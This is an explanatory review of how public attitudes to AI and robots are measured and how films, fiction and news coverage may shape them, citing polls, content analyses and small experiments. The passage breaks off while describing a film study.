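# How public perceptions of AI and robots, shaped by media and fiction, affect adoption, funding and safe use

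## What do people think of AI and robots, and how is it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which ordinarily require human intelligence, such as holding a conversation or recognising a face. A robot is a machine that does physical work with some independence, such as a vacuum cleaner that steers itself or a two-legged machine in a warehouse. Both appeared in fiction long before anyone could buy them, and many people still know them partly through films, novels and the news. These portrayals may shape people's beliefs, which may in turn affect whether and how carefully they use AI and robots, which research governments and investors fund, and which laws pass. The effect of portrayals on beliefs and the effect of beliefs on actions need separate evidence.

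In September 2026, news outlets were carrying warnings about rogue AI agents, meaning programs that act on their own and escape their operators' control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of that month, found that 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These results are consistent with alarming news causing fear and fear leading to demand for rules, but a single reading cannot show how much of the fear the news produced. When asked whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, people gave almost the same answers in September as in March. Supporting a rule in a poll is also different from voting for it.

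An attitude is what people say they think of a machine, an intention is what they say they will do about it, and behaviour is what they do. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025 and criticised researchers for using "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" almost interchangeably, even though acceptance means willingness to use a technology, which an attitude need not include. The usual argument for measuring attitudes comes from social psychology. In Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour (1991), attitudes influence intentions and intentions influence behaviour, but other people's expectations and a person's sense of control also play a part. An employee who dislikes AI may use it daily because the job requires it. In the United States, use of AI has risen while opinion of it has fallen.

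### Samples, questions and scales

How a poll finds its respondents affects how reliable its results are. In a probability sample, pollsters draw respondents at random, so nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, draws home addresses at random, invites the residents to join a standing panel and then weights the answers so that the mix of ages, races, education and party loyalties matches the country's. An opt-in panel takes anyone who signs up, often for a small payment. It is much cheaper, but while weighting can correct its mix of ages, it can't correct careless answers from people who click through questionnaires for money. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth.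 When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

Random samples still carry chance error. Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, so the margin of error on a result near 50% is about 1.7 percentage points either way, and weighting makes it somewhat larger. A two-point change from one year to the next may therefore be due to chance.

Wording matters as much as sampling. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good or more good than harm, with no middle option. In its March 2026 poll, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. The negative shares are nearly the same, but the positive share is much higher in Quinnipiac's poll. Many Americans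 who lean towards AI seem to lean only slightly, and will choose a neutral answer when one is offered. The comparison is imperfect because Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, but a reported share of "supporters" is still incomplete without the list of possible answers.

Respondents also have to decide what the question is about. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans to say in their own words which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% named chatbots and only 8% named robots or science fiction. When people hear the word "robot", they tend to imagine something with a human shape, though the robots they are likely to have encountered are vacuum cleaners. Polls on AI and polls on robots can therefore move in different directions without contradicting each other.

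Psychologists who want a finer measure than one question use a scale, a set of statements whose scores they add up so that quirks in the wording of any one statement partly cancel out. The best known for robots is the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and Tomohiro Suzuki developed in Japan in the 2000s. Respondents rate fourteen statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements are about dealing with a robot, such as having to operate one in front of other people, five are about the influence of robots on society, and three are about robots with emotions. Each group is scored separately, so the scale can show that someone is relaxed about talking to a robot but fears what robots will do to society. National surveys rarely have room for fourteen questions on one topic, so most figures on public opinion come from one to three.

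### Correlation, experiment and the size of an effect

Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and 12.4% were survey experiments, which are better suited to testing causes.

In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited by it, against 19% of those who had heard a little (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). This is a typical correlation, a pattern in which two things go together. Hearing about AI may make people more excited by it, but it is just as possible that excited people read more about it, or that being young or spending time online leads to both. Statisticians can adjust for factors such as age and internet use only if the survey recorded them.

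In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns participants to groups by lot. For example, half might watch a film about a murderous robot while the other half watch something else. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, temperament and everything else, measured or not, so any later difference between them must come from the film or from chance. However, participants usually see one film or article and answer questions a few minutes later, so the results are weak evidence of what thirty years of such films do. Historical cases, such as a funding collapse after a damning report, are real and large, but they happened once, and nobody can rerun them without the report.

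Experiments commonly report results as points on a scale, for example half a point on a seven-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Whether half a point is a lot depends on how widely the answers spread, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread, and call the result *d*. On seven-point scales the standard deviation is often around 1.5, which makes half a point a *d* of about 0.33. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average will give the higher answer about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. If the average had started exactly at the line between liking and disliking, the share of people on the favourable side would rise from 50% to roughly 63%. The same half-point change in the average may come from half the group shifting by one point or from one person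 in six shifting by three.

*Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel's 2019 analysis of European opinion, provides a benchmark for such numbers. It cites a review of field campaigns designed to change attitudes, in which the average effect was a *d* of around 0.22 and effects rarely passed 0.33. A lasting shift of half a point on a seven-point scale is thus about as much as a good deliberate campaign achieves.

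### Opinion in the United States in 2026

Roser, who runs the statistics site Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026, excluding opt-in polls. Pew, Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* each surveyed between 1,320 and 3,488 people. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI. Strong feelings were mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. The five organisations asked different questions and recruited their respondents separately, so a quirk of wording is unlikely to explain the results.

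Pew has the longest series, which The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reprints in full.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In Pew's surveys, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Almost all of the change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and differences since then are within or close to the margin of error. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, news coverage of AI and first-hand experience of it both jumped in the same months, so their effects can't be separated in these surveys. Pew also worded the question differently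 in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after giving a short definition, which may account for a little of the gap between 2021 and later years.

Overall concern about AI has stayed flat, but it has changed within groups. Young adults used to be the least worried. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of those under 30 were mainly concerned in June 2026, the first majority in that age group and about the same share as among people in their 30s and 40s and those over 65. Concern has also shifted between the parties. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. By 2025, the figures were 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats, as Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reported, and Roser gives 49% and 56% for 2026. Since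 the technology was the same for both parties, part of the explanation is probably who governs. In spring 2025, with a Republican in the White House, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. If so, polls about AI partly measure opinion about politicians.

Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"; 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, which is fair, but the answers don't show how likely people think it is. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned about extinction, and the words "could potentially" invite that answer. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on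 their own, the threat familiar from films about machine uprisings.

### Opinion in other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in 25 countries, by telephone in most rich countries and face to face in most poorer ones. In the median country, 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. The United States and Italy had the largest mainly concerned shares, both at 50%, with Australia, Brazil and Greece just behind. South Korea had the smallest, at 16%, and 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited. The mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned only in Israel (29% to 21%) and South Korea (22% to 16%).

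Opinion differs more by age abroad than in America. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Women were more often worried than men in some countries, including Britain (47% compared with 32%).

People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI. The correlation between income per head and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Within many countries, better-informed people are also more excited about AI, but better-informed countries are not necessarily more positive. In the United States, 47% of people had heard a lot about AI and 50% were mainly concerned about it, compared with 14% and 19% in India. About a quarter of Indians did not answer Pew's question on concern and excitement, so India's low level of concern partly reflects people with no view.

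The newest cross-national survey, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), covers 32 countries. On average, people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous. Averaged over all the countries, almost as many people are excited as nervous, and many say they are both, which Ipsos allows. Pew found more pessimism in Latin America, especially in Brazil, where 48% were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. Part of the disagreement must come from the samples. Ipsos interviews online, so in countries where many people lack a connection, its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population. In Pew's data, people who are online almost constantly are also more enthusiastic. Both surveys find that parts of Asia are the most relaxed,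 but the evidence that Latin America is optimistic is weaker.

Worry about AI has also risen relative to other worries. In a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

### Attitudes to robots

The best long-running record of public attitudes to robots comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, which interviewed random samples in every member state in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel analysed the answers of 80,396 people in the 27 countries that took part each time. They added up the answers to three questions (respondents' general view of robots, whether robots are good for society, and whether they are necessary for hard or dangerous jobs) to give a score from 0 to 9. Respondents separately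 rated, also from 0 to 9, how comfortable they would be with particular uses of robots.

| Average score, 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A medical operation by a robot | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| A robot helping old or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

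Over five years, the general opinion of robots fell by a *d* of 0.21 and comfort with robots at work fell by 0.30, about as much as a deliberate campaign usually changes opinion. Comfort with robotic surgery and driverless cars rose slightly, from a low base. Opinion fell most in countries that had liked robots most, such as Sweden, and did not change in Portugal.

Gnambs and Appel suspect that the media contributed to the decline in comfort with robots at work. Most of the drop came after 2014, when news features and documentaries kept warning that machines were about to take people's jobs. The timing fits, but the suspicion remains untested because they had no measure of what people had read or watched, and different people answered in each wave. Personal experience with robots is another possible explanation, but it doesn't easily account for the decline. Robohub's *Study shows public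 perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* (2015) reported that Europeans with more personal experience of robots liked them better, and that such experience was growing. If experience by itself made people like robots, approval should have risen instead of falling.

Opinion looks calmer in the latest wave, from spring 2024. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 62% of 26,415 respondents took a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, one point more than in 2017. The figure was 86% in Denmark and 48% in Greece and Portugal. Eurobarometer had changed the question since 2017, so the similar totals are weak evidence that opinion was stable. On other questions, the share who believed that robots and AI steal jobs fell by six points to 66%, but the share who thought digital technologies good for the economy also fell, by thirteen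 points to 62%. The European Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), led with the majority views.

Humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, have reached public view only recently, and most polls on them come from companies. Hexagon, a measurement and automation firm, paid for a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries in October and November 2025. Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules* reported that 63% would be comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, and 68% would rather have a robot than a person do heavy lifting, but respondents consistently resisted robots in care. TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot* reported that more people preferred machine-like robots (27%) than human-like ones (14%). It also reported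 that 75% of Chinese adults had met a robot and 63% would accept one at home, compared with 30% and 32% in Britain. TechRadar attributes this difference to fear of the unknown, but the two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is at most weak evidence for that explanation.

American polls show a similar preference for robots at a distance. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* (2025) found that 38% were interested. Interest was ten points higher among men than women, and twice as high among adults under 35 as among those over 55. Cleaning floors was the most popular task, and caring for children or old people was much less popular. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and interest in a robot that hardly anyone can yet buy is weak evidence of intent to buy one. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) describes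 a poll by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy. Most people were comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, where customers do not see them, and 39% were comfortable with one at the self-checkout. Respondents expected robots to start taking people's jobs within five years, though not their own.

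## What do fiction and the news say about AI and robots?

The idea that robots will replace human workers is as old as the word "robot". The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, taking it from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company sells artificial workers around the world until they rebel and kill almost everyone. Čapek imagined these first robots as biological machines rather than metal ones, as he explained in a later letter recounted in Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021).

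Mary Shelley had told a similar story a century earlier. In *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist builds a living creature and abandons it, and the creature takes revenge on him. The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of such revenge the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote stories to counter it. Asimov's robots follow three laws. They may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, they must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the other two. In many of the stories the laws conflict, so the robots cause trouble without meaning any harm.

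### Human shapes and extreme outcomes

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops on stories about AI, with more than 150 researchers, journalists, artists and officials. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reports the workshops' conclusions. It covers the English-speaking West, mainly Britain, and is based on expert discussion rather than a systematic count.

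The experts found that fictional AI usually has a human body. People see themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings as humanlike. Fictional machines also tend to do human jobs, and film and television need actors to play them. Giving AI a human body also gives it a gender, which is often exaggerated, as with the muscular killer in *The Terminator* (1984) or the beautiful Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014), whose intelligence is judged by a man chosen because he will find her attractive. Bodiless AI is rarer. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people live underground and worship the system that feeds them, until it breaks down.

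The experts also found that stories tend towards extremes, in which AI either ends disease and drudgery or enslaves humanity. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Dystopias are easier to write because a perfect world offers little conflict. Studios also have a financial reason to approve films that resemble past successes, and the *Terminator* series had reached its sixth film by 2019.

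The third complaint was that too few kinds of people write these stories or appear in them. Women and people of colour have less access to training, money and large audiences. Stock pictures of robots usually show a white plastic figure with European features. The Royal Society's example of an exception is *Conceiving Ada* (1997), in which the AI researcher is a woman and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird.

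Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two Cambridge researchers from the same project, then surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They arranged the hopes and fears they found in four pairs. The table gives a well-known example of each hope and fear.

| Hope | Example | Matching fear | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | *Transcendence* (2014): friends of a dying scientist copy his mind into a computer | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *RoboCop* (1987): a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine and wipes his memory |
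| Ease: a life free of work | *Robot & Frank* (2012): a robot cooks and cleans for an ageing burglar | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947): robots do everything for people and let them do nothing |
| Gratification: every desire met | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system | Alienation: people no longer need each other | Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957): settlers with robot servants can't bear one another's company |
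| Dominance: power over others | Apollonius's *Argonautica*: the bronze giant Talos guards Crete against intruders | Uprising: the machines turn on their makers | *The Terminator*: a military computer network sets out to exterminate humanity |

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope for AI becomes a fear when people lack control over it. A robot that does all the work makes life easier for its owner but threatens the person whose job it takes. In the Terminator films, a defence system built to give its makers dominance rises up when they lose control of it.

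### Film robots and robots on sale

Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 popular films and film series with social robots, which are robots that interact with people. The films mostly showed robots as either extremely sociable or violent, with sociable robots slightly more common. Humans and robots were therefore usually friends or enemies. Unlike the most popular robots on sale, the film robots could cope with many complex social settings and do a range of human jobs.

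A wider set of 134 science-fiction films, with 108 different robots, shows the same gap. Of the 74 human-shaped robots, 68 interacted with people at close to human level. Some metal was part of the body in 63 of the 74, while most real social robots have plastic shells. Both counts are now out of date on conversation, because chatbots can hold conversations that only film robots could manage a few years ago, but the physical skills of real robots have improved much more slowly.

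Murderous robots are less typical than their fame suggests. Of the 59 robots in the wider set that were servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners.

### Is Japanese fiction friendlier?

The press statement for the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts Western stories, which it describes as mostly showing aggressive figures like the Terminator, with Japanese fiction, where AI is more often a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. The review itself makes a narrower comparison between the figures people most often use to portray intelligent machines, which are the Terminator in Britain and Doraemon in Japan. It also mentions Astro Boy, the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968, and Tetsujin-28, a robot that its owner steers by remote control.

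These are famous examples rather than a systematic count, and the Royal Society listed the comparison between cultures among the research still to be done. They are also poorly matched, because *Doraemon* is a children's comic and *The Terminator* is a violent film for adults. R2-D2 from *Star Wars* or the rubbish-collecting robot in *WALL·E* (2008) would be a fairer Western comparison for Doraemon. Even the Terminator protects a child in the second film.

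Japanese fiction also includes dark stories about robots and AI. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son and then sells him to a circus. Tetsujin-28 begins as a weapon of war, and in the animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) a government program becomes conscious and escapes. Japan's best-known robots are probably friendlier than Britain's, but no count supports the broader claim about Japanese fiction as a whole, because the large film counts cover almost entirely English-language films.

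### How researchers measure news coverage

Researchers study the news with content analysis, which turns many articles into numbers. They choose the outlets, dates and search terms, draw a sample if there are too many articles to read, and define the categories they want to count. Several people, called coders, then each sort some of the same articles on their own. If they often disagree, the categories are too vague to be useful.

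Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five newspapers for "artificial intelligence" and found 2,485 articles from January 2009 to September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399, in which each newspaper and each year had the same share as in the full set. Three graduate students first practised on 40 articles and scored 0.8 on a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1. They then recorded the topics, tone, risks, benefits and quoted sources of each article in the sample.

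Analyzing larger collections of text takes more readers or software. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and to mark specific hopes and concerns. Workers agreed 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, so the ratings of single articles are not very reliable, but averages over many articles are more so.

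Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, used a computer program to label 24,827 English-language articles as positive, neutral or negative. The articles, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023, were about generative AI, which produces text or images. One early search term, PaLM, is the name of a Google language model, but it also brought in articles about palms. The researchers noticed this when they read 100 articles themselves, and then required articles to mention Google as well.

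### How positive is the coverage?

Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic articles over the thirty years. AI's share of all articles fell to its lowest level in 1995, after a slump in the field, and rose steeply from 2009. The balance of optimism and pessimism stayed fairly steady, but the reasons for pessimism changed. In 1988 the typical complaint was that AI was making too little progress. By the 2010s, the share of AI articles that raised concerns about losing human control had more than tripled since the 1980s, and worries about jobs had also grown.

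The tripling is based on small numbers, since only 231 passages in thirty years mentioned loss of control. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. They used the same rule every year, so the rise is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

Chuan and colleagues found a more even balance in 399 articles, of which 52.9% mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 47.6% at least one risk. The articles described misuse, job losses and invasions of privacy more specifically than any benefit, but were vague about threats to human existence. Of the 143 business stories, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. The number of negative articles rose as coverage grew, especially in 2018.

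An automated analysis that Xian and colleagues cite found that coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology magazines *Wired* and *Gizmodo* became more critical over the 2010s. More than half of the articles mentioned biased data, surveillance, disinformation or cybercrime, and the newspapers were slightly more negative than the magazines. The articles that Xian and colleagues studied themselves were mostly neutral or positive. Business articles were the most positive, while articles on regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative.

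Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outlets. In the Xian collection, 3,076 items, or one in eight, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, while 128 came from the *New York Times*. Companies usually describe their own products favorably, so the collection's positive tone partly reflects advertising. In the Chuan collection, by contrast, about 60% of the articles came from the *New York Times*. An outlet's politics can matter too. PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* describes an analysis of 584 South Korean articles in which conservative and progressive newspapers differed clearly in how much they presented AI as a source of growth or danger.

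The Fast and Horvitz data end in 2016, before most of the coverage of biased algorithms and years before ChatGPT. Even the Xian collection ends in November 2023, so none of these counts include the warnings about rogue AI agents in autumn 2026.

Researchers also mean different things by "negative". Fast and Horvitz asked whether a paragraph was hopeful about the future of AI, and warn that ordinary sentiment software does not measure this. A report on a program that finds tumours early may be full of words like "cancer" and "death" and still be hopeful about AI. Chuan and colleagues looked for mentions of risk, so an enthusiastic article with one sentence on privacy counts as mentioning a risk. News can therefore be mostly positive in tone while mentioning risks more and more often.

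*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, found that their AI coverage was careful in tone and focused mostly on everyday uses and present effects rather than speculation about the future. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that articles in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed effects on society and the economy, and attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals.

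The tone is warmer outside these newspapers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, collected 21,773 items about the use of language models, the technology behind chatbots, in health. The items were news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and posts on the discussion site Reddit from December 2022 to December 2024. They were generally positive and became more so. Most of the risks they mentioned involved wrong information, and they rarely explained that a language model generates new text instead of looking up an answer. Risks got the least attention on TikTok and Reddit, where ordinary users produce most of the material. Someone who learns about AI from short videos may therefore get a much more positive picture than a reader of the *New York Times*.

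### Who gets quoted

Journalists writing about AI mostly cite people from business. In the Chuan sample, 64.7% of articles did so, while 29.1% cited a scientist and 23.6% an expert outside the sciences, such as an ethicist. Xian and colleagues, summarizing earlier research on four newspapers, note that citizens' views were largely missing.

*Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own AI tools. This correlation need not mean that the quotations make an article positive. A short report on a product launch, for example, is likely to be cheerful and to quote only the seller, whoever writes it.

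Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker compared hand coding with software for identifying speakers in articles from Swiss, German, British and American outlets between November 2020 and November 2022. The software overstated the role of politicians because it counted every name, and articles often name politicians without reporting what they said.

### Which stories the public knows

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested how far the British public recognises and shares the eight hopes and fears. The market-research firm GfK invited its entire online panel of more than 20,000 people, and 1,078 completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but people interested in technology may still be over-represented because only about one in twenty panel members took part.

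Respondents read one sentence for each story, such as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us" for Uprising. They said whether they had heard the idea before, then rated it on two scales of 1 to 10, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as excited or likely, and scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely.

| Story | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
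|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

People knew the stories about work best, with Uprising close behind. Only Ease and Immortality excited more people than they worried. Even the promise of a perfect friend, always there to listen, worried 30% and excited 11%. Cave and colleagues suggest that people see the danger behind a hopeful description, in this case that machines will replace human company, but general wariness of AI would produce the same answers.

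The likelihood figures are harder to compare, because some sentences describe modest changes and others extreme ones. More people expected AI to make daily life "easier" than to let people "live forever", which is unsurprising because the first is a much smaller change. The sentence for Obsolescence also mentioned relationships and socialising, which belonged under Alienation, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have blurred the answers to both.

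Before reading any of these sentences, 622 respondents described AI in their own words. A quarter of them mentioned robots, while 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and every work they named was a film or television series, most often Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). This is weak evidence of how much fiction shaped people's ideas, since someone can take an idea from a film without naming it. Respondents later said whether they had come across each story in the media or in conversation, but their answers don't isolate the influence of fiction either, because the 44% who knew of an uprising could have heard of it from a film, a newspaper or a friend.

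## Do films and novels change what people think of AI and robots?

Researchers mainly use two theories to explain how fiction might change people's opinion of AI and robots. Cultivation theory is about the slow effect of years of viewing, while narrative transportation theory is about the effect of becoming absorbed in a single story. Researchers tested both theories on other subjects, such as crime, before applying them to robots.

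### Cultivation

In 1976, the American communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out cultivation theory to explain how television affects viewers' beliefs. People who watch a lot of television see certain portrayals repeatedly, which makes those portrayals easy to remember. When viewers judge what the world is like, they rely on whatever comes to mind easily, so heavy viewers' beliefs drift towards what television shows.

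Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, describes how this might work for robots. People have a mental model of a robot, a set of linked ideas about what robots are and how they behave. If someone has watched many films in which silver, human-shaped robots are often violent, the ideas "silver", "human-shaped" and "violent" become connected in memory. A real silver robot's appearance then brings violence to mind, even if the robot has done nothing threatening. The effect should be strongest in people who have never dealt with a real robot, because they have no other memories to draw on.

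Gerbner and Gross studied television as a whole. Later researchers often measure one genre at a time, since science-fiction fans see far more robots on screen than people who watch cookery programmes. They also separate estimates of fact, such as how advanced AI is, from feelings and values. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, apply both ideas to AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They describe news and entertainment as having different cognitive and emotional pathways, but their evidence is only associations, so it can't show that the media caused the beliefs.

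Cultivation theory predicts that viewers will come to believe what a genre usually shows. Film robots are slightly more often friendly than violent, so heavy viewers of science fiction could reasonably come away with a good opinion of robots rather than a fear of them.

### Absorption in a story

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that stories persuade by "transporting" people into them. Readers focus on the plot, picture the scenes and start to care about the characters, which leaves them little attention for thinking of objections. An advertisement for a care robot invites objections about price and breakdowns, but someone watching a film about an old burglar and his robot is wondering whether the police will catch them, and may accept without much thought that such a robot would be good company.

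Researchers measure absorption by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". Transportation is much easier to test in a laboratory than cultivation, because one absorbing story should be enough for it to work, while cultivation needs years of repetition.

Science fiction may be less persuasive than other stories because its strangeness reminds people that it is invented. David Rapp and colleagues (2014) put the same information into ordinary and fantastic stories, then gave readers a quiz about the real world. Readers drew on both kinds of story in their answers, but less on the fantastic ones.

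### A story about an android

The strongest experimental evidence that fiction can make people like a robot comes from a museum in Linz, Austria. In *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), Mara, Appel and colleagues introduced 75 visitors to the Telenoid, a puppet-sized android that passes on a distant operator's voice and facial movements. They randomly assigned visitors to read a one-page science-fiction story about the Telenoid, a one-page leaflet about it or nothing. Both texts described its looks, functions and purpose, such as helping old people stay in touch with their families. Each visitor then held the robot in their lap and talked to it for five minutes. The operator asked everyone the same questions and did not know what they had read.

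| Reading before the meeting | How useful is it? (seven-point scale) | Would you get and use one? (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

Story readers were 1.21 points more willing to get a Telenoid than leaflet readers. That is a *d* of about 0.8, more than twice what the best campaigns to change attitudes usually achieve. The leaflet contained much the same information, and its readers were no more willing than people who read nothing, so the story's form probably mattered. However, with about 24 people in each group, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it. The story readers' average was just under the middle of the scale, so they were roughly neutral about owning the robot.

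Mara and Appel reported another result from the same visitors in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). They wanted to know whether a story could reduce the uncanny valley effect. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they look more human, until a robot that looks almost human suddenly seems creepy. Story readers found the Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the other visitors did, according to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction. Because both results come from one experiment, the second does not independently confirm the first.

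The story presented the robot as useful, so the experiment does not show how frightening fiction affects people. Because the researchers did not measure counter-arguing, it is unclear whether the story worked by lowering people's resistance or by showing more vividly what the robot was for. Their analysis favours the second explanation, since story readers wanted the robot more to the extent that they found it more useful.

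### A full-length film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effects of watching a whole film in the mid-2010s. They randomly assigned 56 students, with an average age of 21, to watch one of two little-known science-fiction films from 2012. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief and his care robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is not about robots and follows journalists who interview a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again online about two weeks later.

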